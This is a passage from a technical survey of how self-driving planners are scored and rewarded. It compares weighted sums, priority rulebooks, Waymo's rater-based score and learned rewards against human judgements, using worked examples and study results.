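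The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which came third on the PDM Score but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving and penalties for going too slowly, but that explanation doesn't fit their data well. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress of the eight planners, ahead of two that beat it on Bench2Drive, and the version of Bench2Drive used for the comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

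*SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which had the best closed-loop result, chooses the trajectory with the highest predicted score, so seeking a high score evidently doesn't always make a planner drive badly. Its 262,144 candidates combine 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, all taken from human driving, and NoRD's candidates also come from human motion.

The high correlation is compatible with the reversals that Zhu and colleagues found. A better camera system or network can raise a planner's results on both benchmarks, so the results correlate across different planners. But training one planner to raise its PDM Score may improve the score in ways that do not help on a longer drive. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a correlation across different designs need not hold within one. To find out whether its training worked, a team therefore has to test the same planner before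 and after training, in closed loop and with more than one method of execution.

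## Comparing weighted sums and ranked rules with people's judgements

The PDM Score and Bench2Drive's driving score are both formulas that engineers wrote, so their close agreement doesn't show whether people would like the driving. A more direct test is to show people two drives through the same scene, ask which is better, and check whether a formula ranks the same one higher. Researchers have run this test on weighted sums and on the main alternative, the rulebook, which ranks drives by a list of rules in order of priority.

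### How a rulebook ranks two left turns

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks to specify how nuTonomy's self-driving cars should behave (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*). Each rule has a violation score, which is 0 when a drive obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the breach. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash at least slows down. A rulebook ranks its rules by priority, though it may leave some unranked against each other.

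The car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic can turn now, which makes an oncoming driver slow down by 1 m/s, or wait 12 seconds for a clear gap.

| Rule, highest priority first | Violation if it turns now | Violation if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 |
| Yield to oncoming traffic (speed the other driver loses) | 1 m/s | 0 |
| Do not delay (time spent waiting) | 0 | 12 s |

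The rules apply in order of priority. Neither drive involves a collision, so the first rule does not separate them. The second rule ranks waiting higher because only the immediate turn makes someone slow down. Delay comes lower in the order, so it does not affect the result.

A weighted sum counts every row. If it subtracts 5 points for each m/s the other driver has to slow down and 1 point for each second of delay, turning now scores −5 and waiting scores −12, so the car turns. If the gap were 4 seconds away, waiting would score −4 and the car would wait. Under the rulebook, the car makes the same choice whether the wait lasts 4 seconds or 12 minutes.

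Suppose the car has a clear gap and two ways to make the turn. One cuts 30 centimetres across a lane line. The other stays in its lane but passes a waiting car 30 centimetres closer than it should. Censi and colleagues define drive A as at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more seriously, B breaks some higher-ranked rule more seriously. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping and clearance against each other, neither turn meets this condition, so the rulebook does not rank the two turns either.

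For any two rules, an engineer can leave the choice between them to the planner, rank one above the other, or give them equal rank and add their violations with positive weights. A rulebook can therefore contain weighted sums, but only among rules of equal rank. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

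### The Reasonable Crowd

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook and several trained methods against human choices. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 65 people watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the drive that seemed more reasonable. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Each participant had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test with easy pairs.

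To get one answer per pair, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into a single score for each drive. The drive with the higher score counted as the crowd's choice. This choice usually matches the majority vote on the pair, but the scores also depend on how each drive did in other comparisons.

The violation scores came from fourteen rules covering collisions, clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, yielding, speed and staying in the correct lane. Experts arranged the rules in a rulebook without seeing the judgements, and put collisions with pedestrians at the top. On average a drive broke four rules, and only about 4% broke none, so most comparisons were between two flawed drives.

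The rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the car's left against clearance on its right. On the remaining pairs, it matched the crowd's judgements 78.9% of the time. Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions trained on the judgements, to cover the gaps. They tested every trained method on scenarios left out of its training data.

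| Method | Agreement on all pairs | On the closest calls | On the clearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

People split 60–40 or more evenly on 180 pairs, and more than 90% chose the same drive on 763 pairs.

The weighted sum in this table is logistic regression, which learns one weight for each of the 14 violation scores and picks the drive with the lower total. Helou and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine, which fits its weights differently, but they report its accuracy only in a chart. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so it can represent thresholds and combinations that fixed weights cannot.

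### What the comparison says about fixed weights

The random forest was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the weighted sum, and each method's accuracy varied by about 2.5 points from one test to the next. Using a linear formula therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this dataset. The 0.7-point difference between the weighted sum and the rulebook is too small to favour either.

This result supports linear formulas more than it supports hand-written weights. The logistic regression learned its weights from thousands of human choices, whereas experts wrote the rulebook without using any. Nobody tested a set of 14 weights written by the same experts, which would have been the fair comparison between the two ways of writing a reward by hand. Designers have trouble deciding how much of one goal to trade for another, so the experts' weights might well have done worse than the learned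 ones.

The violation scores also captured some nonlinear effects that a linear formula cannot. For example, the clearance required around a pedestrian grew with the car's speed, and a drive that kept more than the required clearance got a violation of exactly 0. This fits the defence of linear rewards that the features can be nonlinear while the reward remains a simple weighted sum of them.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In one pair of drives, the car hit a pedestrian in the first and another vehicle in the second. Of 34 people, 29 judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable, but the logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. The rulebook cannot make that mistake, because avoiding pedestrians is its highest rule. Helou and colleagues argue that this makes it better than even the random forest in the respect that matters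 most. They could have given collisions more weight in training, but about 14% of the pairs already included a collision.

### How far people agree with each other

No method could match the crowd perfectly, because its members disagreed. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's choice on 84.1% of pairs, though this may be slightly too high because each person's own votes helped determine that choice. The random forest came within two percentage points of that figure. Still, among people who had judged at least 10 pairs, 61% matched the crowd better than the random forest did on the pairs they had seen. On the same measure, 71% did better than the logistic regression and 76% did better than the rulebook with its decision tree.

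A score of 54% or 60% is not a serious problem on pairs where people were almost evenly split, because if 13 of 24 people prefer one drive, a planner that picks the other still does what 11 of them wanted. Errors on the clearest cases are more worrying. On those, the rulebook with its decision tree disagreed with the majority on about 13% of pairs, compared with 7% for the random forest.

Several limits of the study make these figures a weaker guide to real driving. The scenes used two simple maps in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the study could not test whether people find a turn reasonable when it relies on someone else braking. The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. People also find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation, and none of the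 14 rules covered comfort. A weighted sum that balances jerk against progress could therefore match passengers' judgements much less closely than the one in this test did.

The judgements also exposed faults in individual rules. In one scene, the car changed lanes to gain clearance from a pedestrian who was not on the road, and none of the 14 people who compared this with staying in the lane preferred it. In another, 33 of 34 people preferred a drive that passed closer to a pedestrian on the road but much more slowly. The rule already required more clearance at higher speeds, but evidently the increase was too small. A third scene showed that the rulebook had no rule for giving way at a crosswalk. Any weighted sum of the same violation scores would share these faults.

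### When a tiny breach decides the ranking

One pair of drives shows how strict priority can go wrong. In the first drive, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it kept more room but strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook places driving on the correct side above clearance on the right, so it ranks the first drive higher. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the second.

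Unlike a weighted sum, a strict order never lets a large breach of a lower rule outweigh a tiny breach of a higher one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring any breach of a high rule that stays below a threshold learned from data. Suppose the threshold for crossing onto the wrong side of the road is 30 centimetres. A car that strays 20 centimetres over the line then has a violation of 0, and the comparison depends on clearance instead.

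The tolerance has to apply to each drive separately. It may seem just as natural to ignore small differences between two drives, but this can produce a circle:

| Drive | Distance over the centre line | Missing clearance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 60 cm |
| B | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| C | 40 cm | 20 cm |

If differences of less than 30 centimetres in how far the drives cross the line do not count, B beats A on clearance and C beats B on clearance. But C is 40 centimetres further over the line than A, which does count, so A beats C and no drive is best. If each drive is instead allowed 30 centimetres over the line, A and B both have a violation of 0 and C has one of 10 centimetres. B then beats A on clearance, and both beat C.

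This version still has a sharp cutoff. A drive that goes 29 centimetres over the line isn't penalised, while one that goes 31 centimetres over ranks below any drive without such a breach, whatever else the other drive does. A tolerance also has to suit the situation, since going 20 centimetres over the line is harmless on an empty road but may not be when a lorry is approaching.

Strict priority also turns moral questions into yes-or-no choices. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to avoid both. When all collisions had the same rank, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to brake and lowered the impact speed. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit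 the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. With the second ranking, the car therefore avoided fault but crashed at a higher speed. Many people might reject that trade-off, and Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set in regulation after public debate, not left to engineers.

### More rules, and a different order for each scene

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote a larger rulebook with 19 objectives. Putting 19 rules in order one pair at a time would take 171 decisions, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. For the test on the Reasonable Crowd data, the order was:

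1. safety-critical rules, such as not colliding
2. keeping to the road and the correct side of it
3. rules that make traffic safer without preventing an immediate crash
4. behaving in ways that others can predict
5. precautions against possible future dangers

They left out progress and comfort, which the data could not test well.

This rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, and on 81.8% after Chang and colleagues tuned thresholds such as the required clearance. That is slightly above the learned weighted sum and slightly below the random forest, but again the differences are smaller than the variation between tests. Chang and colleagues describe the rulebook as independent of the data, but Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn co-wrote both studies, so lessons from the first may have shaped the second.

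The wording of a rule affected the results about as much as the choice between ranking and weighing. One variant counted a car as on the correct side of the road if its centre was. This changed the preferred drive in 69 pairs and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%. Another variant changed how the software classified vehicles as in front, to the left or to the right. It reversed only 23 preferences but changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. A rulebook's main attraction is that people can explain each choice by naming the rule behind it, but here many of those explanations depended on a technical definition.

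Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 92 scenarios its own order, keeping the safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 86.0%, or to 85.1% when they allowed only neighbouring groups to swap places. Part of this gain is probably chance, because they chose each order to fit the judgements on its own scenario. There are 24 ways to arrange the other four groups and only about 18 pairs per scenario, so at least one order will often fit well by luck.

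At least one of the new orders makes sense, though. In that scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard order favours an evasive move such as a lane change, because it increases clearance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians were the ones who had come close and an abrupt move would be harder to predict. The tuned order puts predictability above clearance. As a more general remedy, Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing breaches the car causes from those others cause.

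Other exceptions are easier to foresee. An ambulance on duty may need to rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should rank distance higher. Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A ranking that puts comfort last forbids this even when the lane is empty, because fixed priorities, like fixed weights, don't adjust to context.

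A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of rules exactly if each rule is either broken or not. To measure how badly a drive breaks a rulebook, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2 raised to the number of rules below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking only the top rule scores 8, while breaking all the others scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. This method ignores how serious each breach is, and the weights become enormous when there are many rules.

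### Switching rules off

A weighted sum can also account for context by dropping rules that don't apply. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to decide which rules are relevant in a scene. Ordinary software then measures violations of those rules and averages them with fixed weights.

Suppose a car moves partly into the next lane to get around roadworks and does everything else perfectly. Under the weights of the extended PDM Score, it loses the 2 points for lane keeping out of a total of 16 and scores 14/16 ≈ 0.88. If the model switches lane keeping off, the car scores 14/14 = 1.

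To train the system, the team searched for recordings in which human drivers scored badly on the rules, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable. People judged only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second clips to be failures. So most of the low scores came from faults in the rules or their weights rather than in the driving. Because the team chose the clips for their low scores, the figure does not apply to ordinary traffic.

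Sun and colleagues also tested scoring methods on 862 pairs of trajectories. GPT-4 had labelled the preferred trajectory in each pair, people had checked the labels, and the team had removed unclear cases. The extended PDM Score agreed with the labels on 56.5% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Even picking the trajectory closer to the recorded human drive did better, at 70.5%, and DriveJudge reached 82.8%.

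That last figure comes more from training on people's choices than from switching rules off. In a smaller version of the system, training on the reasonable-or-not judgements alone gave an accuracy of 58.8%, and further training on preferred trajectories raised it to 80.6%. The last figure also can't be compared with the roughly 80% that rulebooks and weighted sums reach on the Reasonable Crowd data, because those data still include the close calls. Switching rules off is also risky, because if the model wrongly treats a rule as irrelevant, breaking that rule no longer lowers the score.

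### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Rulebooks and weighted sums both need someone to define the violations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure from the robotaxi company Waymo that instead compares a planner's trajectory with ones that people have rated. It covers rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a rider falling off a scooter, where time to collision may be hard to calculate and an emergency may justify an uncomfortable manoeuvre.

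For each situation, software generates up to 64 trajectories and narrows them to about a dozen. Trained raters pick three, at least one of which must be good, and score them from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety violation, a legal violation or a late reaction, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together.

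The Rater Feedback Score checks where the planner's car would be after 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated trajectory lies a rectangle of acceptable positions. A planner inside the rectangle gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(excess)

The excess is how far the car is outside the rectangle, as a fraction of the permitted distance. At each of the two moments, the planner gets the highest of its scores against the three trajectories. The final score is the average of these two scores, with a minimum of 4.

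The rectangles are larger for cars that start at higher speeds. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or faster, the permitted distances after 3 seconds are 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre to the side. After 5 seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. For a car that starts at less than 1.4 m/s, all four distances are half as long.

At an intersection, the score can be the same for waiting and edging out, then fall to its minimum if the car edges out slightly farther. Suppose that raters gave the car waiting to turn left 10 points for staying at the line for the next five seconds. A planner that creeps forward 2 metres in 3 seconds and 3.6 metres in 5 seconds also gets 10, although the car's front may by then be in the path of oncoming traffic. If it creeps one and a half times as far, the excess is 0.5 and the planner gets 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2 at both moments, which the minimum raises to 4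 (unless another rated trajectory is closer).

The minimum score of 4 also keeps the penalty for disasters small. Suppose a bold planner gets 10 points when its plan works and 4 when it crashes, while a cautious one always gets 8 because it brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. If the probability of a crash is r, the bold planner averages 10 − 6r, so it outscores the cautious one whenever r is below 1/3. This matters because some teams already use the score as a training reward.

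The ratings come partly from a formula. The deductions are a weighted sum with hand-written weights, in which one breach of safety counts as much as needless braking and inefficiency together. The raters' discretion reduces the formula's influence, but unlike the Reasonable Crowd data, the score still does not record free choices between drives.

Xu and colleagues show that the score is sensible in some respects. It rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a planner training on rare situations, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. Across 19 planners from different teams, it was only weakly related to the average distance from the recorded human drive, so it measures something that average distance does not. But these checks do not establish that people would prefer the driving of higher-scoring planners.

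Small differences between planners' scores also mean little. The best planner that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986. In 2026, Li, Sun and colleagues, in *NTR*, reached 7.998 with a single model and 8.046 by combining it with a second. The two models differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet the second scored 7.945 on its own. That difference of 0.053 is more than four times the first model's lead of 0.012 over the earlier planner.

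DriveJudge criticises the Rater Feedback Score for assuming a fixed correct solution. That is too harsh, because three rated trajectories allow for more than one good answer. But a sensible trajectory that is far from all three still gets 4 points, the same as one that turns the wrong way.

### Do passengers want a car that drives as they do?

A passenger may want something different from what people prefer when they watch a video or rate a trajectory. One common idea is that the car should drive like its owner. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (2023) sets out a reason based on one theory of driving, which holds that people try to keep factors such as their safety margins within a personal comfort zone. A car with the same habits should stay within that zone too.

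Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the idea with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session they rode through parts of it driven in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to disguise it.

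On average, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% had misidentified their own style. People's preferred style correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, but that believed style correlated at 0.40 with how they actually drove.

The preference depended on the task, and it differed significantly from people's own driving in two of the four, including a left turn after waiting at a traffic light. In a task with a slow car ahead, several people had driven more cautiously than any of the cars they could choose from, and the average choice was bolder than their own driving. One participant, watching a replay of their own lane change, said that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

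Basu and colleagues had only 15 young participants and a simulator that did not move, so they could not settle the matter, but a later study points the same way. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a moving simulator of rural roads in Germany, with two kinds of weather and oncoming traffic. Of 42 participants, 10 dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rode in four styles, one of which imitated their own driving. They tended to prefer a more passive style, and the study did not confirm that people want a car to drive as they do.

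Haselberger and colleagues also point out that human drivers rarely follow the lane centre exactly. Drivers cut bends slightly and move away from oncoming vehicles, especially lorries, whereas most automated cars stay close to the centre. A reward that penalises every departure from the centre would therefore penalise movements that make passengers feel safer.

People do not always prefer a defensive driving style, however. Van Elburg and colleagues cite a simulator experiment with crossing pedestrians in which the preferred style depended on the type of crossing. That simulator did not move either, so participants could not feel how hard the car braked. Simulator participants also have no appointment to reach, and someone who is late for work might give up some of the extra margin that these participants preferred. To find out how much, a study would have to make delay matter to its passengers.

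## Learning or repairing the reward from human choices and driving

If an engineer doesn't know how much safety margin passengers would give up to arrive sooner, software can learn the reward from passengers' choices between drives or from recordings of how people drive. Some methods keep the terms of the hand-written reward and learn only the weights. Others keep the whole formula and correct it, or replace most of it with a neural network trained on recorded driving.

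### Learning the weights from choices

Preference learning infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Take a reward with two terms for passing a cyclist,

reward = w × seconds saved + (1 − w) × metres of room

where w is somewhere between 0 and 1. One drive saves a second and the other leaves an extra metre of room, so the first scores w and the second 1 − w. If a person picks the extra metre, w must be below 0.5, and that single answer rules out half of the possible weights.

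The next question should halve the remaining range, at 0.25. At that weight, 3 seconds are worth as much as 1 metre, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. If the person would rather save the 3 seconds, w lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A third question, 5 seconds against 3 metres, halves that range at 0.375. After ten answers, the range is less than a thousandth wide.

With more terms, the possible weights fill a space instead of a line, and each choice removes the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The remaining half-space contains the weights under which the preferred drive scores at least as high as the other.

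*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* builds a procedure on this idea. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become saving time. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, and software picks the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for the rest through cause and effect. Next, a person answers a series of questions, each a choice between two invented trips. For each question, the software calculates a central point among the weights still possible and creates two trips whose difference defines a cut through that point. After the person chooses, it discards the weights on the side of the cut that favors the rejected trip.

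The number of questions needed to learn n weights grows in proportion to n × log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting range and ε is the desired precision. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 35 questions for four weights and 134 for thirteen, before multiplying by a constant that the formula doesn't specify. Most designers would accept spending an afternoon on questions if the answers settled the weights.

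However, the paper reports no experiments or human answers, and the method may have trouble in practice. The trips are hypothetical, so the person compares lists of numbers and never sees the car move. As the range narrows, the two trips also become almost equally good, and the Reasonable Crowd data showed that people agree least on close calls.

Mistaken answers would also go unnoticed. Each cut divides the remaining weights, so either answer leaves some of them and the answers can never contradict each other. The paper lists this as an advantage. But if the true w is 0.7 and the person gets the first question wrong, all later answers push the estimate up towards 0.5, where it stays. A wrong answer when the options are close does little harm in this example, because the final error is only the distance between the true weight and the cut. It is more serious if a person pictures an empty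 road for one question and a child at the kerb for the next. No single w describes both preferences, yet the procedure would settle on one without any sign of a problem.

### Nearly correct weights

Even an accurate estimate of the weights does not guarantee good driving. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a robot whose reward penalises long paths and squared jerk. The user's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to them.

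| Weights the robot uses | Cost to the user, first destination | Cost to the user, second destination |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 5.84 | 3.39 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 5.92 | 3.56 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 6.36 | 3.39 |

The first estimate does better on the way to one destination, and the second does better on the way to the other. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless an estimate points in exactly the same direction as the true weights, the loss in the worst case has no upper limit, however close the estimate is. The left turn, where the car switches from staying at the line to forcing through as w passes 0.5, is a mild example of the same problem.

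They also ran a driving simulation with four terms: speed, closeness to another vehicle, lane position and heading. They drew 100 random sets of weights, treated some as users and the rest as estimates, and checked whether estimates closer to a user's weights earned that user more reward. The correlation averaged 0.45 but ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the user and the scene. Most random estimates are far from the user's weights, so these results are weaker evidence about estimates that are already good. Success in one scene predicted success in another only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.48. A team that learns weights from choices should therefore judge them by the driving they produce in scenes not used for learning.

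### Keeping the reward and correcting it

A designer who has already written a reward has put some knowledge into it, and two lines of work try to use that knowledge without trusting it completely. The older one, inverse reward design, goes back to a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, state its central assumption as

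probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the drives it produces in the test scenes)

where β measures how careful the designer is. A designer is thus likely to write a reward that works in the scenes they had in mind, and the reward is weak evidence about anything else.

For example, suppose a designer has tested only on roads without pedestrians. On those roads, the car drives the same way whether or not its reward includes a term for giving pedestrians room. The designer could have written either reward, so if the software starts with a 50% probability that the designer cares about pedestrians, seeing the written reward leaves it at 50%. When the car first encounters a pedestrian, it should allow for both possibilities and drive carefully.

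Now the designer also sees a test scene with a pedestrian. Ignoring the pedestrian is worth −5 points to a designer who cares about pedestrians and 5 to one who does not, while giving room is worth 4 to both. With β = 1, a designer who cares would keep the reward that ignores pedestrians with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 0.0001, and one who does not care would keep it with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 0.73. If the designer keeps that reward, the probability that they care falls to about 0.02%.

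He and Dragan used this reasoning to choose test scenes. Their software looks for the scene that would most reduce uncertainty about the true reward and shows the designer how the car would drive there. The designer then revises the reward. They tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who set the weights for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. After four rounds, rewards designed with these scenes led to fewer collisions, road departures and other violations than rewards designed with random scenes or the most crowded ones.

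The useful scenes often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars. In some of the scenes the experts found most revealing, the car broke none of the seven scoring rules but narrowly missed another car. However, the simulator was simple, and its other cars never changed speed. The method also assumes that some setting of the reward is right in every situation. Fixed weights don't meet that assumption if people trade off goals differently in different situations.

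Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, leave the written reward as it is and add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + learned correction

The correction is a neural network that can add to or subtract from the reward at every step. The method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, which may be quite poor. A person then judges which run in each pair is better, and the method refits the correction to all the judgements so far and repeats the process. People therefore judge behaviour that the current reward produces.

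Many corrections to the written reward would fit the same human choices. Suppose it gives 12 points to forcing a left turn and 8 to waiting, and people prefer waiting. The network could raise waiting above 12 or lower forcing below 8. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards lowering, because written rewards mostly go wrong by giving too many points to something the designer did not foresee. They also discourage any correction on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both preferences weaken over the rounds, so the method can still correct places where the written reward gave too few points.

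They tested the method in four settings, three of them taken from the study by Pan and colleagues, including the motorway where cars learned to stop on the slip road. The repaired reward eventually matched or beat every alternative in all four settings, including rewards learned from scratch. In every setting except the motorway, it was also significantly better than each alternative at some stage. On the motorway, the only setting that involves driving, learning a reward from scratch did about as well after the first two updates, so the evidence that repair saves effort is weakest there.

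Software that knew the true reward supplied all the preferences, with some random errors. Real people might make errors that are not random, and might struggle to compare two complete runs. Training on the repaired reward for longer did no harm on the motorway but eventually made results worse in a simulation of insulin dosing. Once a neural network contributes to the reward at every step, people can no longer read the reward and challenge it as they could before. The comparison with a parked car still works for learned rewards, however.

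### Inferring the reward from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no questions, because it infers a reward from examples of how people drive. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same drive. A reward of zero for everything makes every drive optimal, including the recorded one. The most common remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose better drives more often but not always:

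probability of a drive = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all candidate drives

Each extra point of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts the reward until the recorded drives are as probable as possible. For a weighted sum, training raises a term's weight if the term is higher in the recorded drives than the current reward predicts, and lowers the weight if the term is lower.

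The left turn with three options shows how this can go wrong. Forcing through scores 1 on progress and 0 on margin, staying at the line scores 0 and 1, and creeping scores 0.4 on both. Suppose every recorded driver creeps, and both weights start at 1. Creeping then has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 29%, while the other two options each have a reward of 1 and a probability of 35.5%. The predicted averages for progress and margin are both 0.47, but the recorded averages are both 0.4, so training lowers both weights.

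Training keeps lowering both weights past zero. With both at −10, creeping has a reward of −8 and the other options −10, so creeping becomes the most likely choice. The inferred reward now fits the drivers' choices well, but it penalizes both progress and safety, as if the drivers disliked them. If the designer forbids negative weights, training ends with both at zero and all three options equally likely. Recordings from many different scenes would make such an absurd result less likely, but a weighted sum of these two scores still cannot rank creeping highest while rewarding both progress and safety.

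In 2022, the self-driving company Motional put a planner with a more flexible scoring formula on the road. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to stop tuning scoring functions by hand, because fixing one behaviour often spoiled another. Their planner generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, removes unsafe ones and scores the rest with a neural network that has about 88,700 parameters.

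Engineers still choose the network's six inputs, which include time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, the highest jerk and the speed limit. The network gives each input a score that also depends on the other inputs, then adds the six scores using learned weights. The result is again a weighted sum, but the same input value can get a different score depending on the situation.

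Phan-Minh and colleagues trained their driving model on about 556 hours of driving by skilled drivers in Las Vegas. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the model to follow traffic well. They compared it with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, on 3,000 simulated test scenes.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort | Distance from the human drive |
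|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scoring with safety filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 2.20 |
| Learned scoring alone | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 4.48 |

With the learned score, the car drove much more like the human and slightly more safely, but less comfortably. The simulation exaggerated jerk because it moved the car exactly along each plan. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, a hand-tuned score over the same candidates, so it does not show that learning the score works better than writing it by hand.

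On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of the car's behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones. This is impressive in heavy traffic, but fewer than 20 miles are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

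The safety filter is itself a hand-written rule. It assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s², and it rejects the candidate if the gap falls below 1.5 metres. The filter is also used in training, because the network learns from whichever candidate lies closest to the human drive, and that candidate is sometimes unsafe even when the human drive was safe. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left such candidates in, the collision rate in a separate set of simulated scenes rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Removing time to collision from the inputs raised it to 0.055. Much of the planner's safety therefore came from a rule and an input that engineers had specified.

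### Weights that follow the situation

Another way to make the formula flexible is to let the weights change during the drive, as in *Driving Style Encoder* and *Planning on the fast lane*. Rosbach (2024) reports in *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* that this work began with using inverse reinforcement learning to replace manual tuning on straight and curved roads. The learned weights brought the car closer to human drives than the experts' weights did, even when training started from random values.

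He then trained a network to choose the weights based on the planner's own candidates. The training used only 15 minutes of driving in Hamburg, but the planner produced about 5,000 planning cycles from it, with about 5,000 candidates in each. The recordings covered lane following, traffic lights, sharp turns and combinations of these, but the planner ignored moving vehicles. Overall, the network did about as well as fixed weights trained separately for each kind of situation, with someone who knew which kind was coming switching between them.

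In plain lane following, however, constant weights did best because they kept the driving steady, while the network's weights varied even within a single situation. Rosbach's later version uses several planning cycles in a row to learn when to change the weights and when to hold them. He tested it in simulation on an oval track with other cars. All of these results measure closeness to a human drive, so they cannot show whether passengers would notice or like the difference.

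### What recordings leave out

Recorded driving contains very few of the events that matter most, such as crashes. At an average of 30 km/h, 556 hours of driving cover about 17,000 kilometres. If a crash happens once in a million kilometres, the chance that these recordings include one is less than 2%. Even if they did, a company would hardly want to imitate it.

The lack of crashes leaves the crash penalty almost undetermined. Suppose each of the 182,032 scenarios in the Las Vegas data included one candidate that crashes, with a reward 20 points below that of the human drive. The formula gives that candidate a probability of at most one in 485 million. Raising the penalty to a million points would make the recordings less than 0.04% more probable, so the data cannot distinguish between the two penalties. Yet the penalty determines how much progress is needed to outweigh a given crash risk.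 Drivers provide some evidence about the penalty when they turn down a gap in traffic, but only if we already know how risky that gap was.

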